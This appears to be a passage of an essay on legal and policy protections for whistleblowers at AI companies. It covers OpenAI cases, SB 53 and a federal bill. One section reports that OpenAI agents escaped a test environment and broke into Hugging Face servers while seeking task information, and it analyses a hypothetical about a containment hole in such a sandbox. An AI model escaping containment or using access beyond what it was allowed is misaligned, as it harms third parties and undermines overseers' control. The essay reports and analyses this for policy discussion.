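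Mowshowitz uses the case to show that official routes can fail: "Leopold tried going to the board. We know how that turned out." If Aschenbrenner's account is true, this is a strong point, because the board is the first recipient listed in the letter. But the case also weakens Mowshowitz's plan to rely on the first three principles. An anonymous channel would hardly have hidden Aschenbrenner's identity, since his colleagues and managers had already read the memo. And if a company can punish an employee for reporting to its board and give a different reason, a promise to welcome open criticism won't stop it.

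If OpenAI's account is true, the case is instead a problem for Achiam, because his one rule is simple only if staff know what counts as confidential. Aschenbrenner thought he had removed everything sensitive from his document, but OpenAI still found a line it could call a leak.

### Kokotajlo and the Bing test

Mowshowitz cites Daniel Kokotajlo as an example of someone who did the right thing, taking a stand and accepting the consequences "without revealing confidential information". This is true of Kokotajlo's resignation and his refusal to sign the exit contract, but it is harder to reconcile with what he told the New York Times in June about Microsoft's Bing search engine, which Mowshowitz covers later in the same post.

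Daniel Kokotajlo claimed that Microsoft had tested a new Bing in India without the joint safety board's approval. Microsoft first disputed this and then confirmed it. In the report carried by the NZ Herald, he added that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Kevin Roose, who reported both the denial and the confirmation, said such public reversals were very rare.

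Some of this was public before Kokotajlo spoke. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months before its launch, and Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature based on earlier models there in late 2020. But the missing approval was not public, so Kokotajlo disclosed confidential information by Saunders's broad definition, and he was still under an ordinary NDA. It is unclear whether a court would have called this a breach, but Mowshowitz's praise needs at least a qualification, because the most useful specific fact Kokotajlo gave the public seems to have been the kind of thing his NDA covered.

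Kokotajlo's disclosure revealed nothing that would help a competitor copy GPT-4, so on Saunders's reading the third principle already allowed it, without the fourth. If Mowshowitz accepts that reading, he has endorsed a good deal of disclosure, and his objection to the fourth principle applies only to publishing trade secrets and other intellectual property. If he reads the third principle more narrowly, Kokotajlo broke a rule that Mowshowitz wants to keep.

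Later accounts suggest that OpenAI's directors had also heard too little about the test. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that Tasha McCauley, then a director, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test. In a book summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the journalist Keach Hagey also reports that Altman failed to tell the board. An anonymous report sent to every director at once, as in Saunders's version of the second principle, could have informed them without anyone going to the press. This is good evidence for Mowshowitz's preference for fixing the internal route first.

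### Whether sacrifice produces enough warnings

Mowshowitz thinks employees should break the rules only in extreme cases, and the Bing test was nowhere near extreme. Yet outsiders needed facts like this to judge whether OpenAI and Microsoft followed their own safety procedures, and nobody should have had to give up a career to report a skipped review of a chatbot. If the internal channel is bad and there is no regulator, his plan gives employees no good way to report a concern of this size.

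High personal risk discourages careless leaks, which is presumably part of its appeal, but it also skews disclosure towards people who are rich, unusually brave or already convinced that disaster is likely. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. An engineer who thought the chance was 2%, but had much better evidence of one particular flaw, would have less reason to risk everything to disclose it. Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer for Kokotajlo's group, told the Times that if employees can't speak without retribution, "that channel's going to be shut down".

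Some people warn without sacrificing themselves. The Times learned of the 2023 breach from two people who spoke anonymously. OpenAI's executives had told staff about it but not the public or the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer or partner information. Other insiders speak only when a court makes them. In May 2026 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), so this remains Murati's account rather than a finding. Anonymous sources are hard for readers to assess,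 and testimony usually comes years too late to change a launch.

### Whether he answers Saunders

Mowshowitz accepts Saunders's premise that OpenAI needs a reason to build a real channel, but he doesn't say what that reason would be beyond unspecified "other pressure". The regulator he wants would work better than the fourth principle, since it could judge a concern without publishing the company's secrets, but in June 2024 it was only a proposal. A company might also fear that somebody will eventually break the rules, though less so if it knows that most people have too much to lose.

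Saunders's argument also has a weakness, because the fourth principle puts pressure only on companies that sign it, and a company that wants to keep everything quiet has no reason to sign. Getting OpenAI to agree would take a lot of outside pressure, which campaigners could instead use to demand the reporting channel directly. But a signed promise would remain after the pressure faded, provided that someone could enforce it.

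A narrower promise might keep most of that advantage. A company could give up its right to sue over risk-related disclosures while it lacked an adequate reporting process, but keep its right to dismiss staff and protect trade secrets. This would give it a continuing reason to build the process, and employees would not have to trust its managers' motives. Mowshowitz already thinks protection from lawsuits is reasonable. Achiam would probably still object, because product teams might be just as wary of a colleague who could go to the press without being sued.

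## Legal protection for warnings about dangers that are not illegal

A law could protect staff even at companies that have made no voluntary pledge, but in June 2024 AI employees had little such law to rely on. Lawrence Lessig, Daniel Kokotajlo's lawyer, explained in an article for CNN that employees have a right to report illegal activity but no right to report unsafe practices that are legal. The letter's signatories had made the same complaint.

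Mowshowitz accepted this and saw it as an argument for regulation. He wrote that even a safety rule that was hard to enforce would help, because people could at least report breaches of it.

Whistleblower laws usually protect only reports of illegal conduct because they interfere with contracts that people have freely signed. The standard justification for this interference, according to the research group LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, is that the public has an interest in seeing its laws enforced. That justification doesn't apply if a company has broken no law. A 2016 federal law on trade secrets has the same limit, since it lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

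Federal employees, however, have had protection for decades when they disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, and Sayidali and colleagues say that New York, unlike most states, protects more than reports of illegal acts. These exceptions probably do not help most OpenAI employees, because the company is private and based in California.

### The argument that OpenAI's staff were already covered

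A self-described securities litigator commented on Mowshowitz's post that OpenAI's staff already had strong protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act forbids public companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders. OpenAI is not a public company, but Microsoft is, and the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* that the Act also protects people who work for a public company's contractors. The commenter argued that if OpenAI was neglecting a serious security risk, Microsoft's shareholders were missing information that might matter to them, so the Act would protect an OpenAI employee who reported the risk internally, to law enforcement or to Congress.

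The reader described the ruling correctly, but it may not cover OpenAI. The plaintiffs in *Lawson* worked for private firms that ran the Fidelity mutual funds, which had no employees of their own. If the Act had not covered the firms' staff, almost nobody in a position to notice fraud at the funds could have reported it safely. OpenAI is a separate business that supplies Microsoft with technology and has taken its investment. A court might call it a contractor, but would then have to decide whether the Act covers a warning about OpenAI's own conduct. The employee would also need a reasonable belief that someone was breaking the rules on fraud or disclosure to investors, which is different from believing that a model is dangerous.

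The argument is strongest for dangers like the security flaws Saunders described to the Senate, since the theft of GPT-4 could have cost Microsoft's shareholders a lot of money. It is much weaker for dangers that fall mainly on other people. Even for staff at public companies, Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says only that they "may be protected" if their warning implicates securities fraud or a breach of the financial regulator's rules. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* says that AI staff must fit their concerns into securities law or rely on patchy state laws, so they can't tell in advance whether they are protected.

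The reader also noted that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect anyone who goes to the news media. The law would not have protected Kokotajlo when he told the New York Times about the Bing test.

In June 2024, some OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's restrictive agreements with its staff were illegal. That complaint suited a financial regulator much better than one about a dangerous model would have. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican whose office had a copy of their letter to the agency, later introduced the main federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

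### California's SB 53

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. It applies to companies that develop the most advanced models. As signed, it protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk". Roughly, that means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
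- The company has violated SB 53 itself.

The employee is protected when taking the warning to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not when taking it to the press. If the company retaliates, the employee can ask a court to stop it. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

Sayidali and colleagues reasonably criticise the catastrophic threshold as too high, since it would exclude most of the concerns that employees are likely to have, including the skipped review of Bing. But they describe SB 53 as if it protected only warnings that meet this threshold. The law also requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that ignores its framework therefore breaks the law, and an employee can report that without having to predict 50 deaths.

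This partly addresses Jacob Hilton's 2024 complaint that nobody could tell whether OpenAI was following its Preparedness Framework. It also supports Mowshowitz's argument for regulation, since employees can now report a broken safety promise as a violation.

The limit on who can use the law is harder to defend. SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors do not qualify, and an engineer who discovers a danger by accident may not either. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a breach of a statute to the government, including a breach of the new duties SB 53 places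 on companies, so "illusion" is too strong. But an employee outside the safety teams who wants to report a danger that breaks no rule is still in the position Lessig described.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for these safety staff. The company must update whoever made a report monthly, and must normally share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. This covers much of the letter's second principle, though no independent organisation receives the reports.

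By November 2026 California was still working out how to implement SB 53. Ziosi et al. (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, say that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating AI systems. That capacity matters for whistleblowers too, because a state lawyer who receives a warning about a flaw in a model's test environment needs someone who can tell whether it is serious.

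### The federal bills

Grassley introduced his bill in May 2025 with two other Republican senators and three Democrats. Members of the House introduced a companion bill. LawAI traces the Senate bill to the dispute over OpenAI's exit contracts, which it says helped convince employees and lawmakers that existing law had gaps.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover all current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It would protect reports of any AI-related violation of federal law, and of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second protection would close the gap Lessig identified, because the failure need not break any other law. A mistaken report would also be protected, as long as the person making it reasonably believed it.

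Under this wording, the employee has to report a failure to respond, and reporting a danger alone may not be enough. If the company has a plan for the danger and the employee thinks it is a bad one, the dispute will be over whether the company responded "appropriately". The letter's fourth principle left a similar question open, but here a court would settle it.

The bill has a separate, broader definition for security lapses. It covers any lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, and the employee doesn't have to show a substantial danger or a failure to respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo would easily have met that definition, but it is less clear that he sent it to the right people. The bill protects warnings to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or someone else "working for the employer" with the authority to act. An outside board member may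 not count as working for the company, which is a strange gap in a bill that grew out of events at OpenAI.

Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court and request a jury trial. An employee who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, so a confidentiality agreement could not forbid a protected report. The bill also forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", which would probably cover excluding a former employee from a tender offer.

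The rules of evidence may matter more than any of this. The bill's rules come from the law that protects aviation whistleblowers. Employees have to show only that their warning contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them anyway. SB 53 has a similar rule. This partly answers Mowshowitz's doubt that any promise against retaliation is credible, since a company that gave another reason for firing a critic would have to prove it in court.

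None of this was federal law in August 2026. The U.S. Senate had referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues, who were campaigning for stronger protection, called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, although they describe that coverage as an improvement made by the amendment.

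The same campaigners mention a third proposal, the Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft that includes whistleblower provisions. They prefer Grassley's bill and say the draft achieves the same things only "to an extent".

### One warning under both laws

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. Sayidali and colleagues suggest a useful test, which is to ask what would have happened if an employee had seen this coming and told the government.

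Suppose an OpenAI engineer maintains a test environment for AI agents and finds a hole that could let them reach the open internet. Her manager decides that closing it would delay the tests too long, so she writes to a federal agency, and OpenAI fires her.

Under SB 53, OpenAI could first argue that she keeps servers running and has no responsibility for safety risks. If that argument failed, she would still need reasonable cause to expect catastrophic harm. The agents that actually escaped were looking for information for a task, and a court might think that a hole like this risked embarrassment and expense rather than 50 deaths. She could reply that the next agents might do something much worse, but the more she speculated, the less "specific" the danger would look. She would have a stronger case if OpenAI had promised in its published framework to contain agents during tests. Then she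 could report a breach of SB 53, and California's general law would protect her whatever her job was.

The federal bill would suit her much better. Her job wouldn't matter, the hole is specific, and her manager's refusal to close it is a failure to respond. She would still have to persuade a court that someone could reasonably see agents breaking into other companies' computers as a substantial danger to public safety or national security. She seems likely to succeed, though OpenAI's lawyers would certainly contest it.

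Neither law would protect her if she had instead written to Hugging Face to warn it that it was about to be hacked, or if she had gone to a reporter after the agency ignored her letter. The fourth principle was meant for the second case.

### What OpenAI changed

Later in 2024 OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which sets out what the company promises employees who report a problem. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, staff could use this policy to report suspected breaches of the framework. Hilton had asked for somewhere to take that kind of complaint, but neither document created the independent recipient the letter had called for.

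In the summer of 2026 OpenAI came closer to having one. After the Hugging Face break-in, it let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records of the incident. They published a detailed report in late August. Huo says the report revealed the scale of the attack, though the researchers called their investigation "brief". On 12 September Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access, and that letting them see roughly what employees see was "a great idea".

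Evaluators of this kind can learn confidential information without anybody going to the press. But staff have to talk to them, and someone has to decide what the staff are allowed to say.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical point of contact for the METR investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. An OpenAI spokesperson said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

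The three replied a week later in a four-page letter, saying they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they also said OpenAI's handling of the firings was making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

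Each gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang's stated offence was opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it hadn't done so.

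OpenAI rejected all this, saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and said that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators.

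Forlini reported that OpenAI did not publicly link the firings to METR. But OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, in Huo's paraphrase. This suggests that the work was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah treat the case as proof that voluntary oversight fails. All three are campaigners who help AI whistleblowers. Koch also co-wrote the piece with Sayidali, so the two articles are not independent. They point out that two days before the firings, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with outside evaluators. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but the article's charge that it fired people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators doesn't match the reason Wang says she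 was given, and OpenAI hasn't accepted it as the reason for the other two firings.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI retaliated. The company hasn't said which documents or conversations broke its rules, and the researchers can describe only what they remember being told. Wang's account confirms an incident with the email, but not that it deserved dismissal. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details private, since publishing them could expose the information it says the three mishandled.

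The case shows a weakness in relying on outside evaluators, whichever side is right. OpenAI had chosen Korbak to talk to METR. Either he broke a rule that the company has not publicly identified, or it fired him for doing his job. In both cases, his successor will find it hard to know what is safe to say. Clear written rules, agreed with the evaluator in advance, would help. So would a way for the evaluator to request information without depending on one employee's judgement.

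It is harder to say how much the firings have frightened other staff. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, using the term "pacing", which Wang had coined. Only thirteen people had signed the right-to-warn letter, so staff had clearly become more willing to criticise in public by the summer of 2026. But the July letter came before the dismissals, and signing a petition with a thousand others exposes an employee less than helping an investigator does.

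SB 53 was in force by then, and it probably covered the three because they were safety staff. If they had warned their managers about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, and could show that this contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. But neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would count their conversations with METR, including what Korbak said, as protected warnings, because METR is not a government authority or part of OpenAI.
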